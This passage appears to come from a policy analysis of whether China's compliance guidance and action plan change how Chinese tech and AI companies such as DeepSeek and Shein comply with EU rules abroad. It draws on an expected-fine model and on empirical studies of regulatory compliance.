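A lab that cared only about money would ignore the law, because the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance. Free guides and translated rules might reduce that cost to €2.5 million, and the lab would then comply. The AI Office could also achieve this by raising the chance of a fine to 10%, which would make the expected fine €6 million. These figures are invented, and a real lab would also consider its reputation and the risk of losing the market. But the example shows that guidance can influence even a company that weighs penalties against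 profits, if it makes compliance cheaper.

Guidance helps much less when the illegal practice is itself profitable. Shein could tell without a translated statute that advertised discounts should be real. A compliance manager would also have trouble using the $100 million American settlement to alarm Shein's board, because the company expects it to have little effect on its business.

Research outside China gives some support to both explanations. Christine Parker and Vibeke Nielsen surveyed 999 large Australian businesses about competition and consumer law and reported in 2009 that formal compliance systems had some value, but that managers' commitment and resources also mattered. In a 2005 study of water pollution by American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year, mostly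 because other mills took notice. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. Paper mills are very different from chatbot companies, and regulators could inspect the mills, so the effect of fines in that study is probably larger than the effect a European fine would have on a lab with no European office.

Companies can also respond by choosing different markets. FinVolution, a Chinese online lender, studies licensing and consumer protection rules before it enters a country. Its chief financial officer, Xu Jiayuan, said developed countries such as Australia offered more certainty because their regulation was more complete and stable. Better legal information may therefore influence Chinese companies' choice of markets before it changes their conduct in them.

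China's 2018 compliance guidelines already told companies to protect data and privacy abroad, but TikTok, Shein and DeepSeek all got into trouble over privacy afterwards, so the guidelines were not enough. They may still have prevented other breaches, but that is hard to judge because prevented breaches leave no record. The CAC's account of the new plan cites no evaluation of the guidelines.

There is no public evidence so far that the action plan has changed any company's conduct abroad. The strongest possible example is the training-data summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance that researchers in Dublin found after early August, but the companies may have been responding to the AI Office instead. The office had just gained the power to fine providers, and it sent its first formal requests for information three days after the plan appeared.
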